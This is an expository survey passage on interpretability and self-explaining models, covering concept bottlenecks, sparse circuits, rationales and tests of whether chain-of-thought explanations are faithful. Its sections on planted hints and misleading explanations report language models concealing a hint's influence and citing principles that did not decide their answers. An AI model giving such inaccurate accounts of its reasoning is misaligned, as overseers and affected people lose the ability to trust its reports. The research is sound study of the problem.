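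To limit leakage, training often replaces the model's own activations with the correct labels. In another test on the small model, Guide Labs phased this out completely during pretraining. The concepts then matched their names much less well, but the model's general ability did not decline, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the problem. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words the concept promotes. The rating was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when half the activations still came from labels. Steerling itself phased out the labels only in a later stage of training, and its rating held at 3.77.

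### How much of a prediction runs through named concepts

Guide Labs measures the share of a token's score that comes from the concept channels:

$$\frac{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}|}{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}| + |\text{residual}|}$$

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that this share was over 84%. Madsen and colleagues put it at 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after training to follow instructions. Removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which supports the claim that the residual contributes little.

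These figures do not show how much known concepts contribute, because they combine the known and unknown channels. In the "mortgage" example, the concept share is 8/9, or 89%, and the known share is 5/9, or 56%. If the known concepts had contributed 0.5 and the unknown ones 7.5, the concept share would still be 89%, but the known share would be 6%. One test on the small model suggests that the unknown channel matters a good deal. Compressing the vectors of the unknown concepts lowered the concept share from about 90% to 80%, and the residual's share rose to match.

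Nobody chose the meanings of the unknown concepts, so an analyst has to work them out. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that the analyst identifies a concept by finding the words that its vector promotes most. This is direct examination after training, and it carries the same risk of reading too much into a list of words. The advantage over examining an ordinary network is that the model actually uses the vector being examined.

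### The study of human readers

Guide Labs also asked people whether the known concepts make sense. Nine annotators divided up 100 concepts, with typically three judging each one. For each concept, they saw words that were unusually common in the text with that label, but not the concept's name. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were borderline in 27% and were incoherent or noisy in 17%.

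In a second round, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Name | Mean fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The library's name, written by Mistral Small | 3.98 |
| Written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

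The library's names were therefore at least as good as the ones people wrote, and the low ratings for the wrong names show that the annotators did not simply approve anything plausible. But the word lists came from labelled training text, not from Steerling's outputs. The study covered a very small part of the library and tested only whether the names describe groups of text. The annotators never had to use an explanation to predict or correct what the model does.

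### The scaling runs and the benchmark gap

Guide Labs trained diffusion models and the usual left-to-right models, of up to five billion parameters, with and without concept channels to find out whether the channels make a model worse. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the channels make models worse by a small, fixed amount that does not grow with scale. The concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest models but only 4% of Steerling, so its burden should shrink as models grow.

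The runs support the claim that the penalty for using concepts does not grow, at least over the range tested, but they are weaker evidence that it is constant. Error fell slightly faster with additional computing power in the models with concepts than in those without, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the heavy burden on the smallest ones. The target computing budgets for the models with concepts differed by a factor of about 30, and Steerling used roughly 250 times as much computing power as the largest of them. Its error was 2.72, close to the 2.61 predicted by a curve fitted to the small models. A simpler straight-line fit predicted 2.25.

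Guide Labs then compared Steerling with other developers' models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The averages below cover seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
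| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base version scores 51.6 against its peers' average of 57.8, which roughly matches the headline claim that Steerling comes within about 10% of that average. The instruction version scores 33.6 against its peers' 45.4, which is 26% lower. All of these peers date from 2023 to early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of how such a model would perform against current ones.

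The benchmarks also don't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. The peer models had more computing power and different training data, and Guide Labs traced some of Steerling's weaknesses to other causes, such as too little mathematics and code in its training data and a training schedule that blanked out too much of the text. An otherwise identical eight-billion-parameter model without concept channels would be a better comparison. Guide Labs also designed and ran all these tests on its own model, so replication by others would be valuable.

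### Correcting Steerling by hand

Changing one score in a simple concept bottleneck has a known effect on the answer. In Steerling, a user can strengthen a concept by adding its vector to the hidden states in several layers, which is called steering. Guide Labs tried this with 72 concepts, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it read.

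| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but the text read worse. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. The model had not been trained with steering, so Guide Labs included it in the next stage of training. Even then, steering's combined score for concept and quality (1.15) was about the same as prompting's score on the earlier version (1.16).

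Exact arithmetic in the last layer thus does not guarantee that an intervention in earlier layers will work well. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole network is understandable. A user can see that "home loans" contributed 4 points to "mortgage", but not how 32 ordinary network layers activated "home loans".

For that question, Steerling provides only an estimate of which words in the prompt mattered, using integrated gradients. The baseline is the blank that the model learned to fill in during training, which is better than an arbitrary replacement. But the method also runs the model on mixtures of a blank and a word, which the model did not train on.

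### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers tried to make the inside of a network readable without choosing any concepts beforehand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights (connection strengths) in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron in an ordinary (dense) network can take part in many unrelated computations, which is one reason these networks are hard to read. A neuron with so few connections can't easily do this.

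For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the circuit, the smallest set of components that could still do the task. A pruning algorithm removed components by fixing each at its average activation, until removing more would have pushed the error above a set limit. On average, the circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting just the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so its components were necessary as well as sufficient.

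One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has just nine connections and works in two steps:

1. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

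Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and should make the model omit the second bracket. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible description of the circuit, because nobody had observed the error before it was predicted.

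The examples are still very simple. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked easy. Each took a researcher about a day. Some components also had roles outside the task. The circuits show how the model closes a quotation mark, whereas Steerling's concepts concern subjects such as medicine and law.

For a model of a given total size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call the models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

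They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two at every layer with "bridges", small functions that translate activations between them. Training rewarded accurate translation and also required that a computation could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same output as the original. The results are preliminary. If the method works, researchers could read the sparse model's circuits while still using the dense model. The sparse model would then be a proxy for the dense model's internal computation, much like transcoders, which imitate individual layers. Its circuits would explain the dense model only to the extent that both models compute their answers in the same way.

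## Models that state reasons for their answers

A person must still interpret Steerling's concepts and the circuits of sparse transformers, which come as a list of numbers or a diagram. A self-explaining model instead gives its reasons along with its answer, usually in words. Researchers have obtained such reasons in four main ways: by making a model select the words it bases its answer on, training a second network to write justifications, training models on explanations that people wrote, and asking a language model for its reasons. These methods differ most in how strongly they make the answer depend on the stated reason.

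### Selecting the words that decide the answer

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together, a selector and a predictor. The selector takes a whole text and picks out a few words, called the rationale. The predictor receives only those words and must predict the answer from them. One task was to predict how many stars a beer reviewer had given for appearance. From a long review, the selector might pick out "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and the predictor would have to predict five stars from that phrase alone.

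Let $z_t$ be 1 if the selector picks word $t$ and 0 if it does not. If $g(z,x)$ is the predictor's output for the selected words of review $x$, and $y$ is the reviewer's rating, the cost of a selection is

$$\lVert g(z,x) - y\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\sum_t z_t + \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda_1$ for every selected word, and the third adds $\lambda_2$ for every place where a selected phrase starts or ends. Six neighbouring words in the middle of a review add $6\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$ to the loss, while six scattered ones add $6\lambda_1 + 12\lambda_2$, so training favours short phrases. The selector gives each word a probability of being picked. Training samples selections and makes those with low loss more likely.

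Lei and colleagues trained the networks without labels showing which words to select. To check the selections, they used about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. Of the words selected for appearance, 96% came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model based on attention weights and 38% for a linear model. For palate, the score was 80%, still well above the attention model's 65%.

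Those figures show only that the selector finds the right topic. The design ensures that the chosen words determined the rating, because the predictor receives no other part of the review.

However, the selector does see it, and the selector is opaque. It could work out the rating from the whole review and then signal it, for example by selecting "a" for a good beer and "the" for a bad one. The predictor could learn this code, much as the last step of a concept bottleneck can learn to exploit leakage. *FR* (2022) describes a related failure. A text of $l$ words has $2^l$ possible selections, or about a million for 20 words, so early in training the selector mostly passes on uninformative ones. The predictor can overfit to this noise, and the selector then learns from a bad predictor. To prevent this, *FR* has the two networks share the component that converts words into internal representations.

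A rationale is also limited to repeating parts of the input. For example, a selector could highlight "debts: 45% of income" in the loan applicant's file, but the applicant would not learn from this that 45% is too high, or what it was compared with.

### A second network that writes the justification

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that writes reasons for its classifications of bird photographs. A classifier first names the species. A second network, adapted from one that writes captions, then takes the image features and the predicted species and completes a sentence such as "This is a western grebe because…".

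An ordinary caption might mention a large bird with a white neck in the water, which would also fit an albatross. Hendricks and colleagues wanted the sentence to mention what sets the species apart, here the red eye. Their training therefore minimised a sum of two terms, which amount to

$$-\log p(w \mid I, C)\; -\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[\,p(C \mid \tilde w)\,\big]$$

The first term is small when the network assigns a high probability to $w$, a sentence that a person wrote about image $I$ of species $C$. For the second term, the network generates its own sentence $\tilde w$, and a separate classifier predicts the species from that sentence alone. The reward is larger when the classifier assigns a higher probability to the correct species.

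The sentence classifier identified the right species from 59% of the resulting explanations, compared with 22% of plain descriptions. This comparison favours the method because the network was trained using the same classifier. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 images. The full version had the best mean rank, 2.78, which was only slightly better than the 3 expected from random ranking.

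Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspective explanations, which describe how the network reached its output (for instance, that a certain filter had a high activation), from justifications, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justifications because people who know nothing about neural networks can use them. As a result, training never compares the sentence with what the classifier relied on. The people who wrote the training sentences were only describing birds, not giving reasons for a classification.

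In one of their experiments, they gave the writing network a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a brightly coloured species. It produced a sentence about a small bird with a red belly and a blue head, colours that were not in the picture. With a photograph of an orange-yellow oriole and the same wrong label, the colours it named were closer to the real ones, so the image had some influence. But when a classifier makes a mistake, a network of this kind may justify the mistake with evidence that does not exist. A person looking at the photograph can notice this. The loan applicant's file is harder to check, because the heavy debts in the justification would be real even if they had nothing to do with the refusal.

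### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A more direct method is to train on explanations that people wrote for the task itself. The best-known data set of this kind, e-SNLI (2018), adds explanations to an existing collection of sentence pairs, in which the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and "The man is asleep", the answer is "contradiction", and a person might explain that nobody can play a guitar while asleep. Models trained on e-SNLI learn to output such explanations for new pairs. The idea is the same as in TED, the framework for learning from a loan officer's stated reasons, except that the explanations are free text instead of choices from a fixed set.

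With free text, the designer has to decide what comes first. If $x$ is the input, $y$ the answer and $e$ the explanation, the possibilities are:

| Order | How the model produces the pair | Can the explanation affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | $p(y \mid x)\; p(e \mid x, y)$ | No |
| Explanation first | $p(e \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, e)$ | Yes, but the answer may ignore it |
| Answer from the explanation alone | $p(e \mid x)\; p(y \mid e)$ | It must |

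The bird system belongs in the first row because it names the species before it writes the sentence. Lei and colleagues' model belongs in the third. A language model fits the first row when people ask it for an answer and then ask why, and the second when they ask it to think step by step. The reasoning it writes step by step is called a chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought before they answer.

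When a model writes its explanation before its answer, the explanation can influence the answer, though not as the only cause, because the model can still read the question while it writes the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking for an explanation can therefore change the decision that needed explaining. For example, if a lender turns on explanations only for refused applicants who complain, the model might now approve some of them.

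### What the training rewards

Like the loan officers' written reasons, the explanations in e-SNLI describe the task, not the model's computation. Suppose second sentences containing the word "nobody" are usually contradictions in a model's training data, and the model learns the shortcut of answering "contradiction" whenever that word appears. Training would still favor the explanation a person would have written, about why the two situations cannot both be true. It would penalize the faithful explanation, "because the sentence contains 'nobody'". Lei and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model without human rationales, which was possible only because they could use the predictor's performance to judge whether the selected words were sufficient.

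Language models first learn from human text, which includes many examples of people giving reasons. Many are then trained with a reward model, a network that imitates human preferences and scores the whole response, including the reasoning. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested which kinds of reasoning a reward model might prefer. They collected pairs of responses to the same question, in which both responses had switched to an answer suggested in the prompt. One response admitted the suggestion's influence, and the other argued for the answer without mentioning it. GPT-4o, acting as the reward model, preferred the responses that hid the influence, whichever model wrote them and whatever kind of suggestion was used. In the paper's printed example, the response that admitted the influence scored 0 and the other scored 9.

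This is indirect evidence, because GPT-4o stood in for reward models that the developers keep private. The preference makes sense, though, because a reward model has no information about whether the answer would have been different without the suggestion, and a response that wavers and then adopts someone else's answer looks worse than a confident argument. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising the content of a model's reasoning can make it less informative.

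### Sarkar's argument that language models cannot explain themselves

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) goes further and argues that no training of this kind could produce real explanations. When a model is asked to explain an output O, it writes the explanation E the same way it wrote O, by predicting one token after another. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the parameters, activations or training data that produced O, and E cannot report this information if the model has no access to it while writing E. Asking for O and E in a single prompt does not help, since E still has no link to the mechanism. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to describe.

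The harm comes from people mistaking a model's stated reasons for an account of how it produced its answer. Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing fake court cases that ChatGPT had generated. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real.

The weak point in the argument is the "if". In a transformer, the attention heads that help generate E can read activations from earlier positions in the text, including those the model computed while producing O. E could therefore, in theory, correctly report some information about that process, though nothing guarantees that it will. Sarkar also applies the standard inconsistently by counting LIME among the explanations grounded in the mechanism, although LIME uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Experiments are a better way to determine whether E contains anything true about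 the model.

Sarkar would keep these texts. People also explain their behaviour without knowing what their neurons did, and their explanations are still useful. Sarkar proposes that a chatbot should say it can't explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against its answer, which the user can judge on their merits.

### Experiments with planted hints

Most experiments on this question have used a trick. Nobody can list everything that influences a language model, but a researcher can add one influence and check whether the model reports it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with prompts that pointed towards a particular answer. Models of that period, such as GPT-3.5, often followed the suggestion and then gave a step-by-step argument that did not mention it. Chua and Evans used the same design:

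1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, for example A.
2. Ask it again with a cue added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. If the answer changes to B, have another language model judge whether the reasoning credits the cue. Repeating the professor's opinion is not enough. The response has to make clear that it affected the choice.

The table shows how often each model described the cue's influence when its answer had switched.

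| Cue | Qwen (QwQ-32B) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the suggested option, as in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

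DeepSeek-R1 did not mention the professor's influence on its answer 41% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but was not trained to reason, left it out 93% of the time. Reasoning models were clearly more likely to mention a cue's influence, but even they usually left out the less obvious cues. A few of the answer changes that the models did not attribute to a cue may have been due to chance, because answers changed in 1–5% of cases for no particular reason, while the cues typically changed 10–30%.

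Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. According to Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the researchers still saw value in reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but warned against relying on it alone. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models often acknowledged even plain correct hints less than 10% of the time, although the hints made their answers more accurate.

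Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested eleven models in December 2025 with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials overall, 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are not directly comparable with Chua and Evans's higher ones, because Mehta counted every trial, not only those in which the hint changed the answer. Mehta's count therefore includes trials in which a model ignored the hint and solved the problem, and so had little reason to mention it.

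Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate at which they reported hints only slightly, to 21.8%. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised it to 100%. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that had no hint, the models reported one in 68.2% of trials. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models follow the hints more often.

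Mehta also asked each model afterwards whether it had noticed any hints, and 99.4% of the replies in the standard condition were yes. Mehta takes this as proof that the models saw the hints and chose not to mention them. That conclusion is doubtful because models also reported hints that weren't there when told to look for them. They might likewise say they noticed a hint because the question suggests it.

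All these tests treat influence as a switch that is either on or off. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured its strength by asking three small open models each question hundreds of times, with and without a hint. They credited the hint to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. If $p$ is the probability of the suggested answer without the hint and $p'$ the probability with it, then approximately

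$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \alpha_s + \eta$$

where $\alpha_s$ depends on the source and $\eta$ on the question and the suggested answer. If the two add up to 1, an answer with a probability of 25% rises to about 48%, while one at 90% rises only to 96%. In the first case the hint has nearly doubled the answer's chances, but a test that asks the question once with the hint and once without will often see no change and record no influence.

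Hints from the professor had the largest effect, and hints from the friend and the dog had nearly the same effect. In the two models tested further, hints from a predictor with a stated accuracy of zero still pushed answers towards the suggestion. Guo and colleagues measured how much the hints influenced the answers, but not how often the reasoning admitted this influence. Some of the reasoning did admit it, as when one model wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

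### Whether an omitted hint makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object to the conclusion that researchers usually draw from hint tests. They argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false, because any explanation in words must leave out most of what happens in a network. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where the explanations for at least 80% of the switched answers didn't mention the hint. They then examined these cases with other tests.

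In one test, researchers replaced a model's written reasoning with three dots and had the model answer again. If the answer stayed the same, the reasoning had not been needed. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%. So the reasoning often contributed to the answer, although in most settings the model usually reached the same answer without it.

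A second experiment followed the path of the influence. Let $c$ be the reasoning a model writes for question $x$ without a hint, and $c_h$ the reasoning it writes when the hint is there but goes unmentioned. The researchers pasted $c_h$ under the original question, without the hint, and measured how the probability $p_h$ of the hinted answer changed:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,\big]$$

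The effect of hints from a professor differed from zero in all three small models on all three tasks, meaning that the hints changed the reasoning, which then changed the answers.

This is good evidence that the stated reasoning affected the answer, but someone who relies on that reasoning could still be misled. Suppose a loan file contains the note "the branch manager thinks we should refuse", and the model writes a paragraph about the applicant's heavy debts and then refuses the loan. The paragraph may have led to the refusal, but the model would have written a different one without the note. The applicant, who reads only about debts, would not suspect that the manager's opinion mattered.

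Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each response many times and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 samples. They interpret the increase as a sign that the models could report the hint if they had more room. However, the chance rises with $k$ for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If a model mentions it in only 10% of responses, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. For hints in metadata or black squares, the chance stayed nearly flat for the small models. They take this as evidence against random variation, but a mention rate close to zero would produce the same result. The applicant also gets only one explanation, so a mention in another sample would not inform them.

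Their count of mentions is also unreliable. The language model that judged whether a response mentioned the hint found only 31% of the responses that did, and only 36% of the responses it flagged actually mentioned the hint. The results of the three-dots test held up when they kept only responses without any of the hint's words. Their main point also holds. A hint test measures whether a model reports one particular influence, and it provides little evidence about whether the reasons the model gives are true.

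### Predicting a model from its explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the reasons that models do give. They also objected, on practical grounds, that hint tests rely on models falling for hints. As models get better at resisting hints, researchers will have fewer switched answers to examine. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this has not yet happened for small models.

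The new test is a version of forward simulation. If a model refuses the loan applicant and explains that the debts are too high, someone who reads this should be better at predicting what it will do with a similar applicant whose debts are 35% of income. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same data set, which differs in one or two features.
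3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts what the model will answer in the second case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the shares of correct predictions, the normalised simulatability gain is

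$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% of the time with them. The gain is $0.0955 / 0.2750$, or 34.7%, so the explanations removed about a third of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction with explanations, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made predictions worse. Dividing by the error rate without explanations makes it fairer to compare a predictable model with an erratic one.

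Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, all from 2025, on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven data sets. The data sets covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, employees who quit, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers averaged the results over five predictors. The last column below gives the share of explanations with which all five predictors were wrong.

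| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |

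All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. The best result came from Gemma 3 4B, a small model. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, this limits the gain to about 78%, more than twice what the explanations achieved.

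The gain varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where several models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, which means a reader would have predicted its choices better by ignoring its explanations.

The gain also depends on which model is predicting. Explanations raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the five predictors, from 79.4% to 84.2%, and that of Qwen 3 32B, the weakest, from 65.0% to 76.9%. Without explanations, all the predictors tended to expect a changed answer too often. Explanations reduced this bias, so part of the measured gain may come from correcting the predictors' poor guesses about how much a small change in the case matters.

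Mayne and colleagues also compared the explanations in the Qwen models' final responses with the raw chain of thought. On these tasks, the explanations were more useful for predicting what the model would do, although they averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722. One likely reason is that the prompt asked the model to explain its decision, while the chain of thought contains the model's working, where the deciding factor is harder to find.

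### Explanations borrowed from other models

A positive gain can occur without self-knowledge. An explanation of why a patient probably has heart disease might help a predictor because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows averages for the three best models in each family.

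| Family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better for predicting its answers than explanations borrowed from other models, even stronger ones, and the differences are too large to be chance. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that the employee had joined recently, while Claude's stressed low pay, a junior position, age and education. In a second case, the employee had more education and had been there longer. All five predictors got GPT-5.2's answer to this case right when given its own explanation and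 wrong when given Claude's.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. If so, Sarkar's claim is too strong. But the borrowed explanations produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so the predictors could have learned most of what they did from any competent model that agreed with the answer. The models may use similar criteria, in which case the borrowed explanations were also largely true.

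The remaining advantage does not require a model to inspect its own computation either, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the explanation. A model that tends to give weight to how long someone has been in a job will probably also tend to mention it when asked for reasons. Whether the explanation comes from self-inspection may not matter to the loan applicant, as long as the stated criteria are the ones the model applies, but it matters more to an auditor who wants to know what happened in one disputed case.

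### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong when they have it, which happened in about 5–15% of cases. This figure includes some predictions that would have been wrong without the explanation too, so it does not measure how often explanations caused errors.

Researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. It had spared the women both times, and the principle it cited had not decided either case. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

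This pattern, which looks like a model covering up a bias, did not hold generally. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common in cases that differed in education or occupation, but not in cases that differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues therefore think that most failures occur because models have difficulty putting their use of important factors into words. This should still concern lenders, because income and debts are important factors in loan decisions.

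The test has the same weakness as other forms of forward simulation, which the late-payment rule illustrated. Mayne and colleagues took their cases from real data, so correlations like the one between debts and late payments remain. A high gain shows that the explanation helps predict the model's behaviour on similar cases. In this respect, the explanation resembles a small proxy model written in words, and Mayne and colleagues compare it to LIME.

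### The case against existing tests of faithfulness

Herrewijnen and colleagues published a less hopeful assessment in July 2026. They call the explanations of language models highly plausible but "questionably faithful", and argue that the existing tests cannot settle the matter. Most of these tests change the input, for instance by deleting the words that an explanation names, and check whether the answer changes. The tests depend on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified in 2020, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that each fails for language models:

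- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But a language model can give different answers, and different explanations, when it receives the same prompt twice.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, although no person would think the question had changed.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. But a language model may still call a review positive after someone deletes every positive word, because it falls back on what it learned in training.

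They also warn that altered text can be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer, or can contain patterns that it exploits.

These are serious problems for tests that delete words. Herrewijnen and colleagues do not discuss simulatability because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so they do not address Mayne and colleagues' main result. Their objections can still be applied to it. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much the models' inconsistency lowers the possible gain, and found that it accounts for less than half of the shortfall in the two models they checked. When they reworded the prompts for one model in three ways, the gains were between 26% and 30%, with no significant difference. Their second cases came from real records, so the text was not mutilated. None of this settles whether the first assumption holds in its original sense, because a predictor can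 correctly predict what a model will do while being wrong about why.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask whether explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make better decisions. For example, a language model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the final choice to the doctor. Like Sarkar, they would treat the model's reasons as arguments to examine. This works when readers can check the arguments independently, as a doctor can, but less well for the refused applicant, who wants to know what to change before applying again and can't test the answer without access to the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so even on their view the lender would need some way to find out whether its model actually refused the applicant because their debts were too high.

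## How a white-box proxy is built

The lender can also look for the reason in the model's behaviour, without relying on any explanation the model gives. Anyone who can query the model can build a proxy by choosing inputs, recording the black box's outputs and fitting a readable model to them. Finally, they compare the two models on inputs that weren't used in the fitting.

The lender's repayment records are limited by the number of borrowers it has had, but it can invent any number of applicants and run each one through the black box to get an output. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that researchers typically use decision trees as proxies for a whole model. For single decisions, they usually use linear models.

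The last step measures fidelity. For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest measure is the share on which the two models agree. This can flatter a useless proxy. If the black box approves 95% of applicants, a proxy that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95%. For probabilities, researchers often use

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \big(b(x)-w(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x \big(b(x)-\bar b\big)^2}$$

where $b$ is the black box, $w$ the proxy and $\bar b$ the black box's average output. A perfect proxy scores 1. One that always returns the average scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score. Another measure, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is in the same units as the output, so 0.05 means a typical error of about five percentage points.

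### TREPAN

TREPAN, an algorithm from 1996, turns a neural network into a decision tree. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, call the network an oracle, because the algorithm can ask it to classify any case. Ordinary tree algorithms divide a fixed set of records at every question, so they choose the questions near the leaves using very few cases. TREPAN invents more cases whenever it runs short:

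1. Replace the known results in the training records with the network's answers.
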